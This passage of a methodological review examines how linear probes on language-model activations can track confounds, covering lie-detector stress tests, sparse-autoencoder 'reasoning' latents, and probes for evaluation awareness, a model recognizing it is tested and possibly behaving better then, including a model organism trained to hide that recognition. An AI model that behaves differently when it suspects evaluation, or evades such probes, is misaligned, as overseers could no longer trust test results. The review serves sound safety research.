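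A probe can be more accurate because it uses the confound. On the restaurant reviews, the best Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.924 when opinions of food and service were uncorrelated and 0.966 when they usually agreed. A score that depended only on the service would do equally well in both cases, so the gain probably comes from the food. But higher accuracy doesn't reliably indicate greater sensitivity to the confound, since the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

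A probe that responds to the target may also respond to the nuisance. Klein edited inputs to change the opinion of the service, which was the target, and all the near-best restaurant probes responded fully, by 0.84–1.19 of the gap. However, their sensitivity to food, the nuisance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

When Klein trained the probes on uncorrelated data, most of the effect disappeared. CF_N stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both sets of Amazon edits. For the restaurant reviews, it was between 0.02 and 0.28 with Qwen. CF_N understates how much individual reviews moved, because their shifts partly cancelled out. The median absolute change was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits, although those edits were smaller.

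The Amazon reviews suggest that a probe's reliance on the nuisance comes from correlations in its own training data. In ordinary reviews, negations are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both, so probes that picked up natural associations should rely more on negation. But compared with uncorrelated training, training with 90% agreement raised CF_N by 0.11–0.16 for first-person words and by 0.09–0.11 for negation.

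The remaining sensitivity to food has a second possible source, which training data can't fully remove. Let u be the difference-of-means direction for service, and suppose that an edit to the food opinion adds a vector v to the activation. The score changes by u·v, and the gap between the service classes is u·u, so:

CF_N = (u·v) / (u·u) = cos(u, v) × ‖v‖ / ‖u‖

If the service and food directions overlap, the probe responds to food even when its training data were perfectly balanced. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the two directions was 0.65–0.83, perhaps because both partly encode whether the writer is pleased. This geometry predicted the sensitivity of the difference-of-means probes to within 0.11 on average. Logistic regression can find weights that avoid the shared part. It largely did so in Klein's fixed comparison, where CF_N was 0.13 for Qwen and 0.00 for Gemma.

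### Choosing a probe by its conflicting cases

Balanced training requires many texts in which target and nuisance disagree. Researchers who have only a few can still use them to choose between trained probes. Klein compared the probe with the highest accuracy on development data, which is the usual choice, with the probe that had the highest CONFLICT score. For a third option, Klein added probes trained after linear erasure of the nuisance to the candidates. The table gives CF_N on the test data, listed as Qwen / Gemma.

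| Target and nuisance | Highest accuracy | Highest CONFLICT | Highest CONFLICT, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Choosing by CONFLICT lowered the AUROC by at most 0.012 on average, or 0.007 with the erased probes included. Even this drop is probably overstated, because Klein measured it on texts where the nuisance still predicted the target, so some of the lost accuracy had come from the confound.

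The method reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Even the best available choice for Qwen on the restaurant reviews moves by a third of the gap when only the food changes. The method also needs some texts in which the target and nuisance conflict, so it can't help when they agree on every item.

### A progress probe that does not follow the instruction

Researchers can also change the target and keep the rest of the input fixed. A valid score should then change. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran this test on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm. It receives camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction, and outputs movements. They wanted to read task progress, defined as the share of an episode's time that remains (1 at the start, 0 at the end), from the model's activations. On simulated tabletop tasks, a linear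 probe at the first layer of π0.5's language model reached an R² of 0.95.

They then ran the model on recorded episodes after changing only the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple. The images still showed the arm moving the pear to the plate, which makes no progress on a task about an apple. The probe's output hardly changed, so it apparently relied on the images alone. A held-out test set could not have revealed this, because the arm did what the instruction asked in every recorded episode, and progress visible in the images was therefore always progress on the instructed task.

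To make the probe respond, Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained it with the edited instructions included. They gave every edited example the label 1.0, meaning no progress. This label is a proxy, since nobody had recorded the robot attempting the other task, and an arm on its way to the pear may also be getting closer to the apple. Adding these examples was not enough by itself, because the probe could fit a constant label by shifting its overall level. They therefore added a penalty for each pair of activations from the same moment:

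penalty = max(0, m + score with original instruction − score with edited instruction)²

The margin m grows from 0.5 at the start of the episode to 2.5 at the end, so the two scores must move further apart as the original task advances. They also moved the probe to layer 10. With the edited instruction, the probe's output now stayed close to 1, and with the original one it fell as the task advanced. But R² dropped to 0.33, which they attribute to the noisy labels and the weaker progress signal at that layer.

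The retrained probe was trained and tested on the same kind of edit, so its success is weak evidence that it measures progress on the instructed task. A probe that combined progress in the images with a detector for the wrong object would fit these labels just as well. The experiment does show that middle-layer activations contain information about whether the named object is the one in use. When the researchers repeated the training at every layer, the first five layers showed almost no response to the instruction.

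The original probe may still correctly measure how far the robot has got with what it is doing, even if the probe's output doesn't reflect a changed instruction, because the robot may not follow the change either. In a fruit-selection task, the arm reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes after the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the first-layer probe as an alarm for stalled progress, which doesn't require the probe's output to reflect the instruction. The alarm had an AUROC of 0.96 on episodes with disturbed camera images.

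### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Vocabulary is an obvious nuisance for claims about reasoning, since written reasoning is full of phrases such as "let's break this down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words are enough to activate the latents that researchers have interpreted as reasoning features. They selected these latents in the usual way, by comparing 1,000 excerpts each of written reasoning and general web text and taking the 100 latents that differed most.

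For each latent, the researchers found the words that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. In the basic version, they added three tokens to a 64-token excerpt. They then measured how much the latent's highest activation rose, using Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation). They counted a latent as affected if d was at least 0.2 and the increase was statistically significant.

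In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the insertion had at least a small effect on 45–90% of the latents and a large effect (d of at least 0.8) on 23–66%. It had less effect in two older Gemma-2 models, where it affected 43–56% of the latents and had a large effect on no more than 8%. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each latent by the strongest result, which raises these percentages.

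For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, they also compared the levels of activation.

| Text | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Ordinary text with added words | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning text | 558.3 | 144.2 |

The added words close 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning text when measured by the mean, but only 36% when measured by the median. A few very active latents can dominate the mean, so the typical latent probably responds to more than these words. This layer also had the smallest share of affected latents on the mathematical reasoning dataset, so the comparison could look different at other layers.

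The test compares edited text with unedited text, so some of the increase may come from the disruption that any out-of-place words would cause. A suitable control would insert equally common words that don't activate the latent elsewhere. In the layer shown in the table, inserting the words at the beginning of the text was the most effective method for 70% of the latents. Words placed there can influence every later token through attention.

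Ma and colleagues suggest a reason sparse autoencoders might favour vocabulary. One common design penalizes the total size of the latents. In a simplified model, this penalty shrinks each latent by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. Suppose reasoning text always has a component of size 1 in the direction of a cue word, and varies along 100 other directions with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. If the penalty shrinks every latent by 0.2, the cue keeps a value of 0.8, while about 99% of the variance in the other directions disappears. The autoencoder would then have a clear latent for the word but capture almost none of the variation in how the reasoning proceeds.

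Some latents did not respond to the added words. Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, study 248 of these and write counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that strongly activated a latent, and paraphrased reasoning so that the latent became nearly inactive. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. However, it had up to ten rounds of attempts per latent, and such a persistent search would find exceptions to almost any imperfect detector. The result shows that exceptions exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary text.

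### Lie and deception probes

Researchers usually train lie detectors on data in which lying correlates with other properties. For example, a model may lie only when instructed to, and its false answers are usually ones it considers unlikely. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on data that separate truth from such properties.

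The researchers had three models answer 1,486 factual questions twice. The first time, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) described a helpful assistant, and the model answered correctly. The second time, it described a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, and the model answered as that character would. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable because a model playing a role may not be trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for the intention to deceive could reasonably give these answers a low score.

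In these data, the system prompt reveals the label. The researchers therefore put the truthful answers under the character's prompt too. They left the false answers and their prompts unchanged, so any change in AUROC comes from how the probe scores the same truthful sentences in a different context.

Under a shared prompt, truth goes against two other potential nuisances. The truthful answer is now the unlikely one, and it doesn't comply with the instruction to play the character. To examine such properties one at a time, von Klinski and colleagues wrote three further tests in which truth and the nuisance always disagree:

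- For likelihood, a game awards points for wrong answers, and after several rounds the model expects another wrong answer.
- For persona belief, the prompt says that a character privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves her free to answer either way.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the choice is between a correct answer in parentheses and a wrong one in square brackets. Half of the items reverse the brackets.

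The table gives the AUROC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B. Its rows describe what each probe learned to tell apart.

| Training contrast | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
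| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
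| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes looked good with the original prompts, but two of them fell below chance when both answers had the same prompt. Prefilling the answers doesn't explain the drop by itself, because the "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991 when the researchers put both answers under the assistant's prompt instead. That probe reads the model's activations while the model answers a follow-up question, and a model playing a conspiracy theorist might well admit to lying after saying the Moon landing happened.

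The clearest weakness is on the compliance test, where eight of the nine earlier versions scored below 0.4. They usually rated the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. The probe built from "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.956, but its scores of 0.196 with the original prompts and 0.000 on persona belief don't suggest that it detects truth. This is a real example of the problem with CONFLICT, which a probe can pass by tracking the nuisance in reverse.

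Among the earlier probes, Cundy and Gleave's performed best under a shared prompt. They trained it on truthful and dishonest replies to identical prompts, so relying on the prompt would not have helped the probe predict the label. It scored 0.901 on Llama, 0.934 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.955 on Gemma 4 31B. Its compliance scores on the same models were 0.032, 0.989 and 0.355, so the same training data can produce very different sensitivities in different models.

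Von Klinski and colleagues believe that these nuisances at least partly explain the failures in role-play. The evidence is mixed. If reliance on compliance were the main cause, probes with low compliance scores should do worst under a shared prompt. Across the nine earlier versions on Llama, the rank correlation between these two scores is about −0.2, and Cundy and Gleave's probe has the lowest compliance score but the highest score under a shared prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests but only 0.171 under a shared prompt. The researchers infer that other confounds remain. The special tests also use simple questions about numbers, which may not engage a character's beliefs as strongly as a question about the Moon landing.

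Their new probe supports the explanation better because it was trained on different data. It learned from true and false statements in chat format, plus questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, so that the truthful answer is both unlikely and against instructions. As the researchers say, its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 under a shared prompt is more informative, since the training data contained no role-play of this kind. On the Gemma models, the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988. Its weakest results were for characters from fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from Harry Potter on Gemma 3.

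### Which tokens the probe reads

Some of these results depend on which token's activation the researchers read. The first probe in the table was trained on plain true and false statements, using the last token of each. It scored 0.628 with the original prompts, little better than chance. When von Klinski and colleagues instead read the token that marks the end of the model's turn, the score rose to 0.900, and under a shared prompt it rose from 0.607 to 0.898. The end-of-turn token is the same in every answer, so its activation doesn't vary with the identity of the final word. The choice of token therefore determines whether the researchers would conclude that training on plain statements fails in role-play or works fairly well.

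Klein repeated the edits on Qwen with probes that read the last token instead of the average over all tokens. The table shows the sensitivity of the most accurate probe, chosen on development data with 90% agreement in training.

| Target and nuisance | CF_N, average over tokens | CF_N, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 | 0.02 |
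| Opinion, first person | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Toxicity, group mentioned | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Neither rule is consistently safer. Reading the last token roughly halved the effect of first-person words but increased the effects of gender and of the group mentioned. In the four main settings, the best AUROC differed by at most 0.006 between the two rules, too little to choose between them by accuracy. On toxic comments, choosing the last-token probe by CONFLICT reduced its sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but also lowered its AUROC by 0.156, far more than in any other setting.

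## Changing the prompts in tests of evaluation awareness

The edits in the previous section changed the texts that a finished probe scores. Researchers also choose the prompts they use to build the probe, and this choice can decide the result. The clearest case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Researchers can't just ask the model whether it recognizes a test, because the question suggests one. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of recognition in the model's activations.

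### A direction from yes-or-no questions

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their best-known direction comes from 203 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer's token. For each of the 80 layers, they computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations for answers that imply a test and answers that imply deployment (ordinary use).

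Nguyen and colleagues scored each new prompt by projecting every token's activation onto the probe's direction and averaging the results. They used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features instead of exploiting spurious correlations.

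These baselines are too weak to support that conclusion. The real direction's score came from the best of 80 layers, while the random directions' scores came from only one. Noël's word classifier also reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the same 400 prompts. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions with words such as "choice" and "would", and the deployment prompts are real requests with words such as "write" and "me". The two AUROCs are not directly comparable, because the word classifier learned from the labels and the direction did not. Still, any direction that responds to format could separate these prompts. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that ordinary requests resembling mathematics exercises also scored as tests.

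### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prompts and trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Because the requests were shorter (a median of 113 characters versus 248), Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of requests for each bin, giving 1,076 prompts of each kind.

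Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems, without mentioning an evaluation. Devbunova used the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark, as free-form evaluation prompts. Devbunova trained a paired probe on all four groups, holding out a fifth of the data. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

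| Prompts | Intended context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Structured | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening turns from MuTual | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Structured | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. The probe classified almost no requests as evaluation when the rewriting made them more formal but left them free-form, so tone was not the cause. Some of the structured rewrites had accidentally included an answer, which hid part of the format effect. Removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

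The 94.5% may not all be errors, however. The labels record where a text came from, while evaluation awareness concerns what the model takes the text to be. A model might reasonably take a question with four lettered options for a test, even if the question began as a user's request.

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, accurately report this conclusion, describing paired training as recovering a genuine context signal. But the data do not establish it, because both groups of deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, and neither group of evaluation prompts does. A probe could therefore succeed by recognizing where the content came from.

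The MuTual result makes this more likely. The opening turns of dialogues contain no task and give the model little reason to suspect a test, yet the paired probe classified all of them as evaluation. These turns were also shorter than the other prompts, because prompts were matched for length only in the standard comparison. Training the probe on some sources and testing it on others would show whether it learned anything more general.

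Nayan and colleagues asked open-weight models to classify Devbunova's prompts directly, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary transcripts. Low scores would be expected if the labels mostly record where each prompt came from and the models have no reason to associate that source with testing.

Nayan and colleagues also trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the rewrites lowered Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy at classifying the prompts from 0.575 to 0.338. They take this as evidence of a representation that does not depend on format. But the testing and deployment prompts in this dataset are about different topics, and a rewrite that keeps a prompt's meaning also keeps its topic, so the probe may be detecting topic.

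### Thirty-six framing pairs around the same tasks

Noël wrapped identical task text in six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, each a paragraph describing the model's situation. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs, and Noël applied the direction from each pair to the same 400 prompts. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so AUROCs of 0.7 and 0.3 both score 0.2.

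Two studies used this kind of score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that this awareness rises with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no steady trend in the Qwen2.5 models and a decline in Gemma 2, from an AUROC of 0.756 in the smallest model to 0.586 in the largest.

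Noël obtained both kinds of trend from the same four Qwen2.5 models. In the table, the evaluation framing is always the same notice that an oversight team is monitoring the session. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
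| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Four models are very few for a correlation. The correlation of −0.82, for example, depends entirely on the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. If the scores were normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent correlations would typically range from about −0.95 to +0.95. Noël's 36 range from −0.99 to +0.94, so the spread by itself doesn't show that framing matters.

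In a more informative reliability check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed each framing pair's slope (the change in score with model size) on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts, so chance differences between test prompts can't explain most of the variation in slope between pairs. But both halves use the same four models, so this doesn't show that a framing pair would produce the same slope in other models. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the pairs that give a rising trend in one family of models also do so in another.

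The directions also differ between framing pairs. Their average cosine, given in the first section, is only 0.37. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance to a part common to all pairs, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 for two pairs with the same evaluation framing, and only 0.27 for two pairs that share neither framing.

A single pair of texts confounds testing with every other difference between them. For example, the oversight notice differs from the private chat in privacy, formality and the number of people involved, as well as in whether there is a test. Averaging all 36 directions would raise the part they have in common to about 70% of the total, if the parts specific to each framing are unrelated. The common part could still reflect something other than testing that the evaluation framings share, such as a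 formal tone.

### Generalizability theory

To measure how much the framing matters, Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on the choice of test questions, raters or occasions. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + framing + items + model × framing + model × items + framing × items + remainder

The items are the prompts on which researchers test a direction. Noël divided the 400 items into four blocks of 100 and scored every combination of model, framing pair and block. This design lets researchers estimate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each term.

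The "model" term is the part of a model's score that stays the same across framings and items, and it is what researchers want to compare. The "framing" term raises or lowers all models' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order. The interaction between model and framing can change their order. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.16. A would stay ahead if a different framing added 0.05 to both scores, but B would move ahead if it added 0.05 only to B's.

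In the Qwen2.5 models, the model term accounts for 0.8% of the variance. The generalizability coefficient shows what this means for ranking models by their average score over k framing pairs and n item blocks. It runs from 0 (the differences between models are all error) to 1 (none of them are):

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × items)/n + σ²(remainder)/(kn)]

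| Framing pairs | Item blocks | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

If the model variance is set to 1, these results imply a variance of about 47 for the interaction of model and framing and 3.5 for the interaction of model and items. Using more framings reduces the 47 but using more items doesn't, so a study with one framing pair can't rank models reliably, however many items it uses. Even with unlimited framings, the number of items would limit reliability, and reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about 14 blocks.

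The large interaction is stronger evidence against the probe than the small model share, because it means that different framings put the models in different orders. If all four models were equally aware of being tested, even a perfect measurement would attribute none of the variance to the model. Noël also measured agreement between the 36 rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.066.

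Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. For this comparison he used the same calculation for all three, which gives a slightly lower coefficient for Qwen2.5.

| Family | Model sizes | Correlation with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to model | Coefficient, one framing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
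| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +1.00 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The 0.8% figure is therefore specific to Qwen2.5, but a single framing pair is unreliable in all three families. In OLMo-2, the score rises with size for 83% of the pairs, so a researcher who picked one at random would usually see a rise.

The estimates also depend on the 12 framings, which Noël designed to differ from one another. The interaction might be smaller among framings other researchers would write. He replies that both published correlations fall within his range, but that range covers nearly every possible value. The published directions also came from answers to questions, not from paragraphs describing a situation, so his estimates may not apply to them directly.

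The number of framing pairs a study needs is also uncertain. Noël calculates about nine for a coefficient of 0.80, assuming that models differ as much as the published Qwen2.5 scores suggest. But those scores came from a single set of questions, so their spread includes some of the interaction that the calculation is meant to average out. The OLMo-2 data give ten without this assumption. An analysis that treats evaluation and deployment framings separately gives 56 evaluation framings for Qwen2.5.

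### The score of a content-free direction

A score of zero is not the right chance level for these probes. A random direction has several dozen layers in which to do well by luck, and the score counts AUROCs below 0.5 as success too. Random directions also do better than chance at a typical layer, because the activations for the two kinds of prompt differ in many directions at once. Let δ be the difference between the two class averages and tr(Σ) the total variance within the classes. For a random direction, the distance d′ between the class averages, in standard deviations, is given approximately by:

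d′² ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ), AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 1/16 gives an AUROC of 0.57, which is about what Noël's measurements predict. The random directions averaged 0.599.

For a stricter comparison, Noël adapted the control task described earlier. He took the question set that Manek had released and randomly swapped the "test" and "deployment" labels within each question:

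d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, and sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1. Everything else stayed the same. This direction should contain no information about testing, but its scores were 70–116% of the published ones for the four Qwen2.5 models.

The result also depended on how Noël formatted the prompts. Manek's released code contains two formats and doesn't record which one produced the published scores. The smallest model's score of 0.211 is about two standard deviations above its content-free average of 0.148 in one format, but almost equal to its average of 0.206 in the other. The 7B model's score of 0.190 is below its own content-free average in both formats. No model's score exceeded its average by two standard deviations in both formats.

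The swapped direction isn't completely free of content, because slightly more than half of the roughly 200 random signs will usually be the same, which leaves a little of what the questions have in common. The parts specific to each question shrink about as much as this common part, so the swapped direction contains the common part in roughly the same proportion as a single question's direction does. The score ignores which way a direction points, so this remainder can raise the content-free average. The effect is probably small here, because a single question's direction has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full one. Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs would remove the remainder.

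### The two scaling studies

Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek to prompt wording. His experiment shows that wording can reverse a trend, but it probably doesn't show that wording caused this disagreement, because both studies appear to have used the same 203 questions from Nguyen and colleagues. However, the studies used different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Formatting can make a large difference. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

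Noël judges that the upward trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues remains after his correction. Larger models usually have more layers, and therefore more chances of a high maximum, but adjusting for this lowers the correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561. He did not run the content-free control, a more demanding test, on their 15 models. He also found that two of the released score files seem to have layers and items swapped. Correcting this would change the sign of the relationship with size in the study concerned. He takes no position on which arrangement was intended.

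Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the Qwen models, partly because their scores didn't rise with size and partly because the models had reportedly been trained on benchmark data. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with only 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should affect a model whatever the framing, so varying the framings could help show whether contamination or framing explains the scores.

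Manek's main finding was that the best layer for the probe moves from late in small models to early in large ones. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model, and up to 83% in one case. The AUROC is nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the data determine which layer scores highest.

The early peaks also suggest a simpler explanation than awareness, which is that the prompts contain different tokens. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention module and numbered the layers from 1. The peak for Qwen2.5-14B is at a relative depth of 0.021, which in a 48-layer model is the input to the first layer. At that point each token still has its fixed input vector, unaffected by the rest of the prompt, so the AUROC of 0.754 can only reflect which tokens the prompts contain.

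### Testing probes within one dataset

Noël's results concern the reliability of a score, and he says they don't settle whether models represent being tested. To address that question, researchers would need to know which prompts a model recognized as tests, and to compare prompts from the same dataset so that the probe can't distinguish them by source.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used models' written responses as a sign of whether they recognized a test. They built a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probe separated ordinary user requests from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. Among 1,000 MASK questions, however, the probe's score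 hardly predicted whether the model's response mentioned a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four models its peak was lower than that of a random direction. But at least 93.9% of responses showed no sign of awareness, so there were few positive cases to predict, and a model may recognize a test without saying so.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it believes it is being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. This mark provides a label that doesn't depend on the model's remarks about being tested. The model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 0.1% when they stated in the system prompt that this was not an evaluation, so the mark doesn't depend on the questions'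 format alone.

They then tested whether activations from before the answer predicted the mark within each of four datasets. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. One of these, from the study that had supplied Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs, reached 0.931 on the BBH dataset. But BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe used passages in which the original model had mentioned being tested. Its median AUROC was 0.661. It reached 0.794 on ordinary user requests but was close to chance on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

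These results are evidence against the contrast-based probes, but they come from a single model and the mark is an imperfect label. The mark tends to appear on prompts where the original model said that a question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). A probe could therefore detect such suspicion and still fail to predict the mark. Donnelly and colleagues also built every probe on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, and retraining may have changed the relevant directions.

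## Interventions on activations

The tests described so far show what a probe's score depends on, but not whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see how its output changes. There are three common ways to do this. For a direction v of length 1:

- Ablation removes the activation's component along v: h′ = h − (v·h)v
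- Interchange replaces that component with its value on another input, the source: h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v
- Steering adds a fixed amount of v, whatever the input: h′ = h + αv

If the component is 3 on the current input and 5 on the source input, ablation sets it to 0, interchange sets it to 5, and steering with α = 10 sets it to 13. Any of these interventions can change the output just by disturbing the network, so researchers need to compare each with other disturbances of similar size.

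### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed the removal test that later work builds on. They studied BERT's final activation for each word, which the model's output layer uses to predict that word. They removed a grammatical property from the activation with iterative nullspace projection, the repeated fit-and-remove procedure described earlier, and measured how often the output layer still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94%.

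| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
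| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's activations, but removing this information did no damage, so the output layer doesn't need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it earlier in the network. Removing the directions that encode parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the output layer uses something in the part-of-speech directions.

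They draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but here the control undermines it. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many directions at random produces 94% of the drop. The properties also can't be ranked by importance from the size of their drops, because each round of the procedure removes one direction per class, so properties with more classes tend to lose more directions.

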